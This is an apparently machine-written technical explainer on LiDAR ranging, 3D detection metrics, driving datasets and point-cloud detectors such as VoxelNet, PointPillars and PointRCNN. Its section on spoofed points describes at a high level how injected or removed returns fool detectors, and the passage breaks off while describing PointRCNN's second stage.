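# LiDAR 3D object detectors and how they fail on spoofed or corrupted returns

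## How a LiDAR measures a scene and how 3D detectors are scored

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) measures distance with laser light. The sensor fires a short pulse and calculates the distance to the reflecting surface from the time the reflection takes to return. A LiDAR on the roof of a car does this around a million times a second in different directions, producing a point cloud, a set of positions in space where the laser hit something. Most of the more ambitious self-driving cars carry at least one LiDAR. The practice dates back to the 2007 DARPA challenge, the US defence research agency's contest for driverless vehicles, where the top three teams all had several LiDARs (Li and Ibanez-Guzman, 2020, *Lidar for Autonomous Driving*).

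A 3D detector is a neural network that takes a point cloud, camera images or both, and outputs boxes labeled "car", "pedestrian" or "cyclist", each with a confidence score. Some detectors, such as VoxelNet, first sort the points into a grid of small cells, while others, such as PointRCNN, work on the individual points. Both kinds do well on ordinary streets in dry weather, but they can fail when points that should be in the cloud are missing or when the cloud contains points that no real object produced.

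### Distance from delay

Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second). The pulse has to go out and come back, so the distance is half of what light covers in the delay:

distance = speed of light × delay / 2

A LiDAR places a surface at 30 m when the reflection arrives 200 ns after the pulse left. A timing error of 1 ns shifts the point by 15 cm. *Vision meets Robotics* (Geiger, Lenz and colleagues) gives a distance accuracy of 2 cm for the scanner that recorded KITTI, the oldest of the big driving datasets. That corresponds to a timing error of about 0.13 ns.

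Engineers call this scheme direct time of flight, and *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, lists it as the most common kind. Guo (2025) analyses the mainstream design in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*. A detector turns incoming light into a voltage, and a timer records when the voltage crosses a threshold. Each reflection that crosses the threshold becomes a return, and each return becomes a point. If the threshold is too low, stray sunlight can cross it, and if it is too high, the sensor misses faint echoes from far away. Guo sets the threshold at five times the background noise, which keeps the chance of a false crossing below 3 in 10 million at each comparison. The maximum range is then the distance at which a real echo crosses the threshold half the time.

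In Li and Ibanez-Guzman's formula, the received power falls with the square of the distance, so a surface at 100 m returns a hundredth of the power to the sensor that it would at 10 m. The received power also depends on how reflective the surface is, the angle at which the pulse strikes it, and how much light the air lets through, which fog and rain reduce. Eye-safety rules limit the laser's power, so makers cannot simply raise it to get stronger echoes.

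A pulsed LiDAR detects returns by their brightness and timing alone, so light of the right wavelength that arrives at the right moment can register as a return even if the sensor didn't emit it. Li and Ibanez-Guzman name strong sunlight and other cars' LiDARs as sources of interference. Some LiDARs avoid most of this interference by emitting light continuously, sweeping its frequency, and calculating distance from the difference in frequency between outgoing and returning light. They need better lasers, though, and pulsed sensors still dominate the market.

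### From pulses to a point cloud

The classic automotive LiDAR is a stack of lasers, each at a fixed vertical angle, spinning around an upright axis. The sensor converts each pulse's horizontal angle (azimuth), vertical angle (inclination) and measured range into x, y and z coordinates. KITTI also stores each point's reflectance, or how strongly the surface sent the light back. The Waymo Open Dataset adds elongation, which is how far the returning pulse has stretched beyond its normal width. Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019), who introduced that dataset in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, found that a return both faint and stretched is a strong sign of dust, fog or rain, while faintness alone is not. One pulse can also produce two returns, for instance when it clips the edge of a car and continues to the wall behind.

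A LiDAR that spins ten times a second takes 0.1 s per scan. A car driving at 20 m/s moves 2 m in that time, and software has to correct for the motion. Newer sensors steer the beam with a tiny mirror on a chip or light the whole scene with one flash, but they still output a list of points.

A solid object blocks the laser and leaves an empty region behind it, called its LiDAR shadow. Geiger and colleagues' scanner sat 1.73 m above the road. If the far edge of a car's roof is 10 m away and 1.5 m high, the lowest pulse that clears it hits the road about 75 m from the scanner, and the scan has no points on the road between the car and that spot. A person taller than the scanner casts a shadow that extends indefinitely. Shadows also widen with distance. An object 1.8 m across at 10 m hides a strip 5.4 m across at 30 m, enough room for two cars parked side by side.

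### How quickly the points run out

The pulses fan out, so the gaps between them grow with distance. If a sensor's measurements are 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° apart vertically, the spacing at 10 m is 3.5 cm by 7 cm. (KITTI's sensor is close to this. It has 64 beams over 26.8° and measures 1.3 million points a second at ten turns a second, which works out to about 0.18° by 0.42°.) At that distance, the rear of a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high returns about 1,070 points, in 51 columns and 21 rows. At 50 m both gaps are five times as wide, so the count drops by a factor of 25 to about 43, in roughly ten columns and four rows.

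The count of 43 assumes that every pulse produces a detectable return. Dark paint and sloping panels reflect less light back to the sensor, so some of those returns will fall below the detection threshold. A cyclist or pedestrian at the same distance is a much smaller target and may produce only a dozen points, from which the detector has to tell a person from a signpost.

### Boxes, overlap and average precision

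To score a detector, people first draw the true boxes by hand. Sun and colleagues describe each upright box with seven numbers: three for the centre, three for length, width and height, and one for the heading. The detector predicts boxes in the same format, and the scorer needs a rule for when a predicted box matches a true one.

The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover together. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. The threshold is usually 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists.

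An IoU threshold of 0.7 can reject a box that is misplaced by only tens of centimetres. For example, a detector might predict a box of the right size and heading for a car 3.9 m long and 1.6 m wide, but place it 35 cm too far forward and 20 cm too far to the side. Seen from above, the predicted and true boxes share 3.55 × 1.40 = 4.97 m². Each covers 6.24 m², so together they cover 12.48 − 4.97 = 7.51 m², and the IoU is 0.66. The prediction fails, and the scorer counts the predicted box as a false alarm and the real car as missed. If the car is 1.5 m high and the predicted box is also 10 cm too high, the 3D IoU is 0.59. The same horizontal shift lowers the IoU more for small objects. For a pedestrian box of 0.9 m by 0.86 m, the IoU seen from above is only 0.31.

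Average precision (AP) turns these matches into one number for a class of object. The scorer ranks all the predicted boxes by confidence and goes down the list. At each step it computes the precision, which is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and the recall, which is the share of real objects found so far. *Perspective-Invariant 3D Object Detection* (2025) sets out the version now standard for KITTI, which averages the precision over 40 evenly spaced levels of recall:

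AP = (1/40) × Σ p(rᵢ), where p(rᵢ) is the highest precision at recall rᵢ or beyond

Using the highest precision at each recall level or any higher one smooths out wiggles in the curve, as the survey *3D Object Detection from Images for Autonomous Driving* (2022) explains. Suppose a scene has four cars and the detector outputs five boxes, which in order of confidence are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The precision used is 1 up to a recall of one half and 0.75 from there to three quarters. Beyond that it is 0, because the detector misses the fourth car. Averaged over 40 recall levels, AP is (20 × 1 + 10 × 0.75 + 10 × 0) / 40, or about 0.69. The mean AP over classes is mAP.

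If the detector also reports a phantom car, one that does not exist, with more confidence than any other detection, AP in this tiny scene drops from 0.69 to 0.48. In a test set with tens of thousands of cars, the same phantom would hardly change AP, even if it appeared 8 m in front of the vehicle carrying the LiDAR. AP gives no extra weight to boxes in that vehicle's path. A detector can therefore have an excellent AP and still be easy to fool, and studies of attacks mostly use a different measure.

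### KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo Open

*nuScenes Revisited* (2025) begins its history of the field with KITTI. The KITTI data came from a Volkswagen estate car with one 64-beam LiDAR and four cameras, driven in daylight in and around Karlsruhe in the autumn of 2011. Each scan holds about 120,000 points. The 3D benchmark has 7,481 point clouds for training and 7,518 for testing, and KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation* specifies that detections are matched to objects by 3D box overlap. KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* gives the 0.7 and 0.5 overlap thresholds and sorts objects into easy, moderate and hard by their height in the camera image and by how much of them is hidden or cut off. KITTI ranks methods by their moderate score. It averaged precision over 11 recall levels until October 2019 and has used 40 since, so older published scores are not directly comparable with newer ones.

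nuScenes, which Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) introduced in *nuScenes*, covers Boston and Singapore in 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds, with 1.4 million labelled boxes. Rain makes up 19.4% of its labelled frames and night 11.6%. The car had six cameras, five radars and a single 32-beam LiDAR, whose beams cover 40° of height. If they are evenly spread, one or two of them strike the rear of a car 50 m away. To make up for this, a detector may use the last half second of data, or ten scans. For PointPillars, a fast grid-based detector, going from one scan to ten raised mAP from 21.9 to 28.8, with most of the gain coming from the first five.

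Caesar and colleagues replaced IoU with the distance between box centres on the ground, because a bicycle detected slightly to one side can have no overlap with its true box. They count a match when the centres lie within a set distance, and average the results over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. The car box above with an IoU of 0.66 fails on KITTI but passes all four nuScenes limits, because its centre is 40 cm off. Their main metric, the nuScenes detection score, gives half its weight to mAP and half to scores for position, size, heading, speed and attributes such as whether a person is sitting or standing. On the test set, PointPillars had an mAP of 30.5 and a detection score of 45.3.

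The Waymo Open Dataset began with 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds from San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View, with about 12 million 3D boxes. Each car carried five LiDARs and five cameras. An average frame holds 177,000 points, against 34,000 for nuScenes. Waymo has since enlarged the dataset to 2,030 scenes. It uses KITTI's match thresholds, and its *3D Detection* ranks entries by a version of AP that weights each correct box by the accuracy of its heading. Objects with more than five points normally belong to the easier of two levels, and those with five or fewer to the harder. Objects with no points do not count, so a detector is not penalized for missing a car that a lorry hides completely.

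Sun and colleagues' baseline, a PointPillars model, got worse as points thinned out with distance. Its AP for vehicles at the easier level was 82.3 within 30 m, 59.2 from 30 to 50 m and 35.7 beyond that. When they ignored height and compared the boxes from above, AP beyond 50 m rose to 64.8. Much of the long-range loss therefore came from vehicles that the detector found but whose boxes did not fit well enough in height.

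### How returns go wrong

Occlusion occurs when one object blocks the laser from reaching another, and it leaves the ordinary shadow described above. Dirt on the sensor's window has a similar effect in a fixed direction. In bad weather, drops and snowflakes scatter the light. They send some of it back early, which creates points in empty air, and weaken the light that continues to the real surface behind them. Researchers call unintended changes like these corruption, a term that also covers noise and lost beams, and have built corrupted versions of all three datasets to test detectors.

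Spoofing means deliberately making a sensor accept a false signal as a real measurement. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) treats two forms of it as the main threats. In an injection attack, the attacker adds false points so that the detector reports a phantom object, and the car may brake unnecessarily. In a removal attack, the attacker suppresses real points so that the detector misses a real object, and the car may drive into it. Injected points can also hide real ones, because in the paper's simulation the nearest return in any direction nearly always removes those behind it, as a solid object would. A removal attack leaves a gap that, unlike a natural shadow, has no object at its near end. Such a gap is at most a clue to an attack, since open sky and very dark surfaces can also leave gaps with no object in front of them.

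Injection and removal attacks are both measured by attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the detector reports the phantom or misses the real target. Zhang and colleagues judge success with an IoU threshold of 0.7, which can undercount injections and overcount removals. A phantom that the detector reports half a metre from its intended place can count as a failed injection, though a car would still brake for it. A real car that the detector finds but boxes with an IoU of 0.66 counts as successfully removed.

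Attacks also differ in what the attacker has to know about the detector. A white-box attack uses the detector's design and trained weights to calculate which changes to the points will shift the output most. A black-box attack does not use this information. Zhang and colleagues' simulated injections are black-box because they replay returns recorded from real vehicles and present the same false points to every detector.

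## VoxelNet and the detectors that divide space into a grid

Neural networks for images work on a regular grid of pixels, but a point cloud has no such order, and most of the space it covers is empty. Early 3D detectors handled this by dividing space into small boxes, called voxels, and describing each one with a few numbers that engineers chose, in some cases just whether it held any points. *VoxelNet* (Zhou and Tuzel, 2017) replaced those numbers with ones that the network learns during training, and most leading detectors still work this way.

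VoxelNet builds on PointNet, a network published earlier the same year by Qi and colleagues that learns directly from raw points. PointNet handled about 1,000 points at a time, but a LiDAR scan has about 100,000. VoxelNet therefore runs a small PointNet inside each voxel and passes the results to a network much like an ordinary image detector.

### Sorting the points

VoxelNet's car detector covers the space up to 70.4 m ahead of the sensor, 40 m to either side, and from 3 m below it to 1 m above. Its voxels are 0.2 m long, 0.2 m wide and 0.4 m high, which makes a grid of 352 × 400 × 10, or 1,408,000 voxels. To find the voxel for a point, the program subtracts the lower edge of the range from each coordinate, divides by the voxel size and drops the fraction. For a point at x = 20.1, y = 1.5 and z = −0.7 m:

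x: (20.1 − 0) / 0.2 = 100.5, so 100

y: (1.5 + 40) / 0.2 = 207.5, so 207

z: (−0.7 + 3) / 0.4 = 5.75, so 5

The point falls in cell (100, 207, 5), counting from zero. KITTI's scanner is mounted 1.73 m above the road, so the point is about 1 m above it, at the height of a car door.

With the beam spacing of KITTI's scanner, an upright surface that fills the face of a voxel returns about 35 points at 10 m, 9 at 20 m and one or two at 50 m. VoxelNet keeps at most 35 points per voxel for cars, and 45 for pedestrians and cyclists, choosing at random when a voxel has more. The cap saves computation and reduces the imbalance between crowded and sparse voxels, which Zhou and Tuzel thought might bias the detector.

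More than 90% of the voxels are empty, and VoxelNet stores only those that contain points. It finds each voxel's place in memory with a hash table, where lookup time does not depend on the number of entries. This lets it group the points by voxel in one pass.

### The voxel feature encoding layer

Each point starts with four numbers: x, y, z and reflectance. VoxelNet adds the point's x, y and z offsets from the mean position of the points in its voxel, which makes seven. If the mean in voxel (100, 207, 5) is (20.08, 1.52, −0.75), a point at (20.10, 1.50, −0.70) gets the offsets 0.02, −0.02 and 0.05 m. The offsets describe the shape of the surface inside the voxel.

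A linear layer then multiplies the seven numbers by a matrix of learned weights to produce 16 numbers, called features. A normalisation step rescales the features, and the next step sets the negative ones to zero. The layer uses the same matrix of 7 × 16 = 112 weights for every point in every voxel of the scan.

The network then applies max pooling, which takes the largest value of each of the 16 features across all points in the voxel. For example, with two features and three points A = (0.2, 0.9), B = (0.7, 0.1) and C = (0.4, 0.3), the pooled result is (0.7, 0.9), regardless of the order of the points. Finally, the layer concatenates each point's own values with the pooled values. Point A becomes (0.2, 0.9, 0.7, 0.9), which describes both the point and its surroundings.

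VoxelNet has two of these layers. The first turns 7 numbers per point into 32, and the second turns 32 into 128. Another linear layer and max pooling then produce a single list of 128 features for the voxel, whether it held one point or 35.

### Convolutions and anchors

The features now form an array of 128 × 10 × 400 × 352 numbers, which Zhou and Tuzel call a sparse tensor because most of its entries are empty. VoxelNet fills the empty entries with zeros and applies three 3D convolutions. Each one computes new features for every cell from that cell and its 26 neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. After all three, each cell draws on a block seven cells wide, or 1.4 m. The convolutions also shrink the ten height levels to two, which VoxelNet stacks into one flat map of 400 × 352 positions with 128 features each, like an overhead image with 128 colour channels.

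The last part is a region proposal network, which Zhou and Tuzel adapted from image detection. It runs 2D convolutions over the map at three resolutions and combines the results. At each position it scores a few anchors, boxes of fixed size that it can accept, reject or adjust. For cars, the anchors are 3.9 m long, 1.6 m wide and 1.56 m high, in two orientations at right angles. The network places both at 200 × 176 positions, so it scores 70,400 anchors per scan.

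In training, an anchor counts as positive (a car) if its IoU with a true box, seen from above, exceeds 0.6, or if no other anchor fits that box better. It counts as negative if its IoU with every true box is below 0.45, and training ignores the anchors in between. The misplaced box from the IoU example, which fails on KITTI at 0.66, would be positive as an anchor, and the network learns to correct it. There are seven corrections, for position, size and heading. Two of them are:

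Δx = (x of true box − x of anchor) / d

Δl = log(length of true box / length of anchor)

Here d is the diagonal of the anchor's base, 4.2 m. That box's forward error of 35 cm gives Δx = −0.083, and a car 4.2 m long gives Δl = 0.074. Dividing by the diagonal and taking logarithms keeps the corrections small and similar in scale.

The loss is the number that training tries to make small:

L = 1.5 × (mean score error over positive anchors) + (mean score error over negative anchors) + (mean correction error over positive anchors)

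A scan may have a few dozen positive anchors and tens of thousands of negative ones. If VoxelNet averaged the classification loss over all of them together, the network could get a low loss by classifying every anchor as background, so it averages the loss for positives and negatives separately. The box corrections use a smooth L1 loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so that one badly placed box does not dominate the loss.

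### How accurate and how slow

On KITTI's test set, VoxelNet had an AP of 65.11 for cars of moderate difficulty, 33.69 for pedestrians and 48.36 for cyclists. (These scores and the others from 2017 and 2018 below use the old average over 11 recall levels.) The car score was 79.26 when boxes were compared only from above, so many of the failures were cars that VoxelNet had found but whose boxes did not match vertically.

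Zhou and Tuzel also built a version of VoxelNet with hand-crafted features to test whether learned ones mattered. On the validation set it scored 59.75 for moderate cars, against 65.46 for VoxelNet, and the gap was wider for pedestrians, at 40.18 against 53.42. This baseline also used 2D convolutions in place of the 3D ones, so the comparison is not quite fair to the hand-crafted features. Lang, Vora and colleagues (2018) ran a cleaner test in *PointPillars*, changing only the encoder, the part that turns points into features. With cells 0.16 m wide, VoxelNet's encoder had a bird's-eye-view mAP of 74.4, and three hand-crafted ones had 72.0 to 72.9. With cells 0.28 m wide, the scores were 71.9 and 65.6 to 67.6. Learned features do help, but by less than VoxelNet's own baseline suggests, and mostly when each cell holds more points.

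VoxelNet's main problem was speed. It took 225 ms to process each scan. The 3D convolutions took 170 ms of that because they processed all 1.4 million voxels, including the empty ones. In 225 ms, KITTI's scanner delivers two more scans, and a car at 20 m/s travels 4.5 m.

### SECOND: skipping the empty voxels

SECOND (Yan, Mao and Li, 2018) keeps VoxelNet's general design but uses sparse convolutions, which skip empty voxels. According to Lang and colleagues, this cut the run time to 50 ms. SECOND also raised the 3D test score for cars of moderate difficulty to 73.66. Its bird's-eye-view score, 79.37, was almost the same as VoxelNet's, so nearly all of the gain came from boxes that fitted better in 3D. According to *PillarNet* (Shi, Li and Ma, 2022), SECOND's architecture was the basis for later voxel detectors.

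SECOND also changed VoxelNet's training loss, which treats a box that faces backwards as a large error even though it covers the same space. SECOND uses the sine of the angle difference, which is zero for a reversed box, and a separate output to predict which way the car faces. It also replaced VoxelNet's two averages with the focal loss, which multiplies each anchor's error by (1 − p)², where p is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. An anchor with p = 0.9 keeps a hundredth of its error, so the thousands of easy background anchors add little to the loss.

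The most influential change was probably ground-truth sampling, which is now standard practice. The survey *Advancements in Point Cloud Data Augmentation for Deep Learning* (2023) traces it to SECOND. KITTI has few labelled objects, with only a handful in most scans. As *Curricular Object Manipulation in LiDAR-based Object Detection* (2023) describes the method, a program copies every labelled object and its points from the training scans into a database, then pastes random objects from the database into each scan during training. SECOND's version deletes any pasted object that collides with one already there. Lang and colleagues pasted in up to 15 cars and 8 cyclists per scan, and found that the method added about 3 points of mAP.

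A pasted car can violate the laser's geometry by standing behind a wall with all its points intact, or by lacking the shadow that a real car casts. *PanoNet3D* (2020) points out that most methods ignore this and keep pasted objects that no real LiDAR could see. Its own pasting method removes any object with fewer than three visible points. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on unrealistic pasted objects makes detectors more likely to accept points that an attacker has injected.

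### PointPillars: columns instead of voxels

PointPillars, by Lang and colleagues, drops the division by height. It sorts points into columns 0.16 m on a side, called pillars, that run the full height of the range. Covering the same area as VoxelNet takes 440 × 500 pillars, of which only 6,000 to 9,000 contain points. Each point gets nine numbers, the seven from VoxelNet plus its horizontal offsets from the pillar's centre. A single linear layer and max pooling turn each pillar into 64 features. These features form a flat map, so the rest of the network needs only 2D convolutions, which graphics processors run quickly.

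PointPillars took 16.2 ms per scan, or 62 scans a second, and the encoder took 1.3 ms of that. It also scored slightly higher than SECOND on the KITTI test set, with 74.99 for moderate cars, 43.53 for pedestrians and 59.07 for cyclists. Lang and colleagues caution that they measured the speed on a desktop graphics card, and that the detector processed only about a tenth of each scan because KITTI labels only objects in the camera's view.

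On larger datasets PointPillars fell well behind the voxel detectors. Shi and colleagues attribute this to its thin encoder rather than its missing height levels. In PillarNet they kept the columns, made them narrower (0.075 m on nuScenes) and added a deep network of sparse 2D convolutions. PillarNet reached an mAP of 66.0 on the nuScenes test set, against 30.5 for PointPillars. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes columns as the better balance between speed and accuracy. The figures for DSVT, a 2023 detector that exists in both forms, support this. In the comparison in *PointLAM* (Shang, Zhang and Ma, 2026), the pillar form took 73 ms and scored 71.0 on Waymo, while the voxel form took 116 ms and scored 72.1.

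### CenterPoint: no anchors

Anchors fit badly when a car is at an angle to them. A car of exactly the anchor's size, turned 45° to both anchor orientations, has an IoU of at most 0.41 with any anchor. VoxelNet normally labels anchors with so little overlap as background, so the car gets a positive anchor only because VoxelNet always counts the best-fitting one as positive.

CenterPoint, which Yin, Zhou and Krähenbühl published in 2021, doesn't use anchor boxes. For each class, it outputs a heatmap of the scene from above, with a peak wherever the network places the centre of an object. For each peak, the network also predicts the object's exact position within the cell, height, size and heading. Since a centre has no orientation, a car at 45° is no harder to match than a car at any other angle. CenterPoint changed only this last part of the detector. Shi and colleagues compare PillarNet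 with two versions of CenterPoint, one with SECOND's encoder and one with PointPillars'.

### The leading detectors in 2025 and 2026

SECOND and CenterPoint begin with sparse convolutions but then place the features in a full two-dimensional grid that also stores the empty cells. Doubling the detection range quadruples the size of that grid. Fully sparse detectors do not build it, and Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) call them the mainstream approach in *Shape-Prior-Based Point Cloud Completion for Single-Stage Fully Sparse 3D Object Detection*.

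LiDAR returns come from the outside of a car, so the voxel at its centre is usually empty, and a fully sparse network has no features there from which to predict a box. VoxelNeXt (2023) predicts the box from the occupied voxel nearest the centre. SAFDNet (2024) spreads features outward from occupied voxels until some reach the centre.

*FSHNet* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) improved on both. In training, it ranks the five occupied voxels nearest each object's true centre by how well they predict the box, and learns from the best. Using five candidates instead of one raised AP for vehicles from 70.8 to 72.5 in a test that used a fifth of the training data. FSHNet also divides the scene into long strips and applies attention within each strip, which lets distant voxels exchange information directly. A final step splits the voxels into finer ones, which mainly helps with detecting pedestrians.

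Liu and colleagues compared detectors that use a single LiDAR scan on Waymo's validation set. The scores below are AP weighted by heading, at the harder of Waymo's two difficulty levels.

| Detector | Year | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 2018 | 63.3 | 51.3 | 57.0 | 57.2 |
| PointPillars | 2018 | 63.1 | 50.3 | 59.9 | 57.8 |
| CenterPoint | 2021 | 65.7 | 63.2 | 68.5 | 65.8 |
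| VoxelNeXt | 2023 | 69.4 | 68.6 | 72.2 | 70.1 |
| LION | 2024 | 70.7 | 73.2 | 75.8 | 73.2 |
| SAFDNet | 2024 | 72.3 | 73.1 | 76.2 | 73.9 |
| FSHNet | 2025 | 74.0 | 73.9 | 76.9 | 74.9 |

Detection scores for pedestrians rose more than 20 points in seven years, about twice as much as those for vehicles. Small differences in such tables mean little, though, because CenterPoint scores 65.8 here, 67.6 in Shang and colleagues' table and 63.3 in Zhang and colleagues' tests, all on the same data.

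FSHNet still had the best single-scan score in Shang and colleagues' comparison of September 2026, and it reached 75.2 on Waymo's test set. They measured it at 99 ms per scan, while Liu and colleagues measured 123 ms on an older card. UniMamba led the same comparison on nuScenes, with an mAP of 70.2 and a detection score of 74.0 on the test set. UniMamba and LION both arrange the voxels in a long sequence and process it with a network whose computation grows in proportion to the sequence's length.

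The highest published scores on the Waymo Open Dataset, 80.2 on the validation set and 81.8 on the test set, come from *STELLAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger model that uses more than LiDAR. Li and colleagues, most of whom work at Waymo, trained the 483-million-parameter network on 50 million driving examples. STELLAR combines four successive frames from LiDAR, cameras and radar with a map, so its scores are not directly comparable with those in the table. The extra training seems to matter more than the extra sensors. In a smaller version with 96 million parameters, camera images raised the score from 74.9 to 75.7, and the map raised it to 76.1. The same version scored only 66.8 when trained on the Waymo Open Dataset alone, against 75.7 with the full training. STELLAR still uses a PointNet-style encoder on voxels for LiDAR points, much as VoxelNet did, and it finds objects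 by their centres.

### What a few false or missing points change

In all these detectors a point first affects the voxel it falls in, so one false or lost point can change whether that voxel is occupied. Distance makes this worse, because a VoxelNet voxel on the side of a car holds about 35 points at 10 m and can lose several without much effect, but holds only one or two at 50 m. In a fully sparse detector an empty voxel has no features, so a car that returns no points leaves the network with almost nothing to predict from. Liu and colleagues added attention because sparse convolutions cannot pass information between two groups of occupied voxels that are too far apart, whereas a dense network can pass it through the empty cells between them.

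With max pooling, a single unusual point can change a voxel's pooled features however many ordinary points the voxel holds, while losing an ordinary point may leave them unchanged. In the example above, removing point C leaves the pooled result at (0.7, 0.9). Adding a false point with features (1.5, 0.2) would change the result to (1.5, 0.9), and concatenation would copy the 1.5 into the description of every real point in the voxel. Both changes also move the voxel's mean, and with it the offsets of the other points.

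Shang and colleagues call max pooling "Winner-Take-All" for a related reason. In training, only the point with the largest value receives a gradient, and strong signals from the background can override weak ones from an object. They replaced max pooling with each point's difference from the local mean, and the nuScenes detection score rose from 71.42 to 71.59. The gain is small, and they measured it on ordinary scans, so it is weak evidence about how either method handles false points.

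The network's later layers respond to patterns of voxels that resemble the objects it saw in training, whether or not a real object of that class produced them. Lang and colleagues report that PointPillars easily confuses pedestrians with poles and tree trunks, which are also narrow and upright. The shapes that a detector has learned can help it with incomplete objects, but only up to a point. Wang and colleagues tested this with a method that groups the points that seem to belong to one object, aligns them with a complete model of a car, pedestrian or cyclist, and copies points from the model into the empty voxels. On KITTI's validation set, this raised the AP of FSDv2, a fully sparse detector, from 53.03 to 55.62 for pedestrians of moderate difficulty and from 62.20 to 64.71 for cyclists, but by only 0.28 for cars. The gains suggest that the detector had not fully made up for the missing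 points by itself.

Shang and colleagues removed points evenly across whole scans. LION, which scores 74.0 on complete Waymo scans in their comparison, fell to 63.2 with half the points left, 49.6 with a quarter and 20.6 with a sixteenth. Their own detector, PointLAM, works on individual points without merging them into voxels, yet its scores were only 0.6 to 1.3 higher than LION's at each of these densities. Most of the loss therefore comes from the missing points, not the grid.

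## PointRCNN and detection from individual points

A grid detector merges all the points in a cell into one list of features, which loses some information about their exact positions. *PointRCNN* (Shi, Wang and Li, 2018) described a detector that works directly on the points, without a grid. Its first stage labels every point as object or background and proposes a box from each object point. A smaller second-stage network then uses the points in and around each proposal to correct the box and give it a new confidence score. When it appeared, PointRCNN ranked first among published methods on KITTI for cars and cyclists.

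### PointNet and PointNet++

A network that reads points directly should give the same answer whatever order they are listed in. PointNet, by Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), ensures this with max pooling, which VoxelNet later borrowed. Qi and colleagues compared max pooling with other ways of handling order by classifying 3D models into 40 kinds of object. An ordinary network that read the points as a plain list got 24.2% right. Sorting the points first raised that to 45.0%, averaging the features gave 83.8%, and max pooling gave 87.1%.

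Qi and colleagues call the points that determine the pooled result the critical points, and prove that there are never more of them than pooled features. In their tests, PointNet lost only 3.7 percentage points of accuracy when half the points were missing, while VoxNet, an early grid network, fell from 86.3% to 46.0%. These results are weak evidence about distant cars, because the test objects had 1,024 points spread evenly over a complete surface. Removing half still left 512, whereas a car 50 m from a LiDAR returns about 43 points from one side. PointNet also stayed above 80% when a fifth of the points were random outliers, but only if its training data included outliers.

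PointNet pools the whole cloud at once and so misses local detail. Qi, Yi and colleagues (2017), in *PointNet++*, applied it to small neighbourhoods instead, in three steps:

1. Choose some of the points as centres by farthest point sampling, which repeatedly picks the point farthest from all those already chosen. With points at 0, 1, 2 and 10 m along a line, starting from 0, it picks 10 and then 2.
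2. Collect the points within a fixed radius of each centre.
3. Run a small PointNet on each group, using positions relative to the centre.

The output is a smaller set of points with richer features, and the network repeats the steps on that set. Farthest point sampling covers the scene more evenly than random sampling, but it also favours isolated points, whether they come from a distant pedestrian or a snowflake.

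A radius that suits dense areas may catch only one or two points in sparse ones, so PointNet++ groups points at several radii and combines the results. Qi and colleagues also dropped a random share of the points from each training example. With both changes, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point when they cut the test objects from 1,024 points to 256. A version with a single radius and no dropping failed on sparse clouds.

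To label every original point, PointNet++ then passes features back from the small set to the full one. Each point receives an average of the features of its three nearest neighbours in the smaller set, weighted by 1/distance². If the neighbours are 1, 2 and 2 m away with values 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, the weights are 1, 0.25 and 0.25, and the point receives 0.7. The network combines this with the features it computed for the point during downsampling.

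### Stage one: every object point proposes a box

PointRCNN takes 16,384 points from each scan and repeats some at random if the scan has fewer. Its PointNet++ backbone reduces them to 4,096 centres, then 1,024, 256 and 64, and then upsamples back to all 16,384 points.

This stage needs no labels beyond the 3D boxes. Real objects do not overlap in 3D, so any point inside a ground-truth box belongs to the object, whereas a box drawn on a photograph also contains background. Training ignores background points within 0.2 m of a box because hand-drawn boxes vary slightly.

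Only a small share of the points belong to objects, so PointRCNN trains with the focal loss, which Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, developed for image detectors that score about 100,000 locations per picture:

loss = −α × (1 − p)² × log(p)

As in SECOND, p is the predicted probability of the correct class. The fixed weight α is 0.25 for object points and 0.75 for background. Without α and the squared factor, the loss would be the usual cross-entropy.

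Suppose a scan has 500 hard object points (p = 0.3) and 15,884 easy background points (p = 0.9). With cross-entropy, each background point adds only 0.105 to the loss, but together they add 1,674, compared with 602 from the object points. Almost three quarters of the loss comes from points the network already classifies correctly. The squared term in focal loss cuts the background total to 17 and the object total to 295. With α included, object points still account for 85% of the loss.

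Each object point also predicts the centre of its object. Instead of predicting the distance directly, PointRCNN divides the 3 m on either side of the point into 12 bins of 0.5 m, picks a bin, and then predicts a small correction called the residual. It does this separately for the two horizontal directions:

bin = (offset + 3) / 0.5, rounded down

residual = (offset + 3 − (bin × 0.5 + 0.25)) / 0.5

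If the centre is 1.3 m from the point, (1.3 + 3) / 0.5 = 8.6, so the centre falls in bin 8. That bin covers 1.0 to 1.5 m and its middle is at 1.25 m, so the residual is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1. The network recovers the position by adding 0.1 × 0.5 m to 1.25 m.

If the network chooses a neighbouring bin by mistake, the box moves half a metre. For a car 3.9 m long and 1.6 m wide, that leaves an IoU, seen from above, of 0.77 if the error is along the car but only 0.52 if it is sideways. Even so, Shi, Wang and Li found that bins gave more good proposals than predicting the offset directly, and that training converged faster. PointRCNN divides heading into 12 bins of 30°. It predicts height without bins, because most objects stand at about the same level, and size as a correction to the class average.

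A car with hundreds of points produces hundreds of overlapping proposals. PointRCNN goes through them from most to least confident and deletes any whose bird's-eye-view IoU with a more confident one is above 0.8. It passes the 100 most confident remaining proposals to the second stage.

### Stage two: the box in its own coordinates

The second stage makes each proposal 1 m longer, wider and higher, and collects the points inside. It keeps up to 512 of them, along with the features and label each point received in the first stage.

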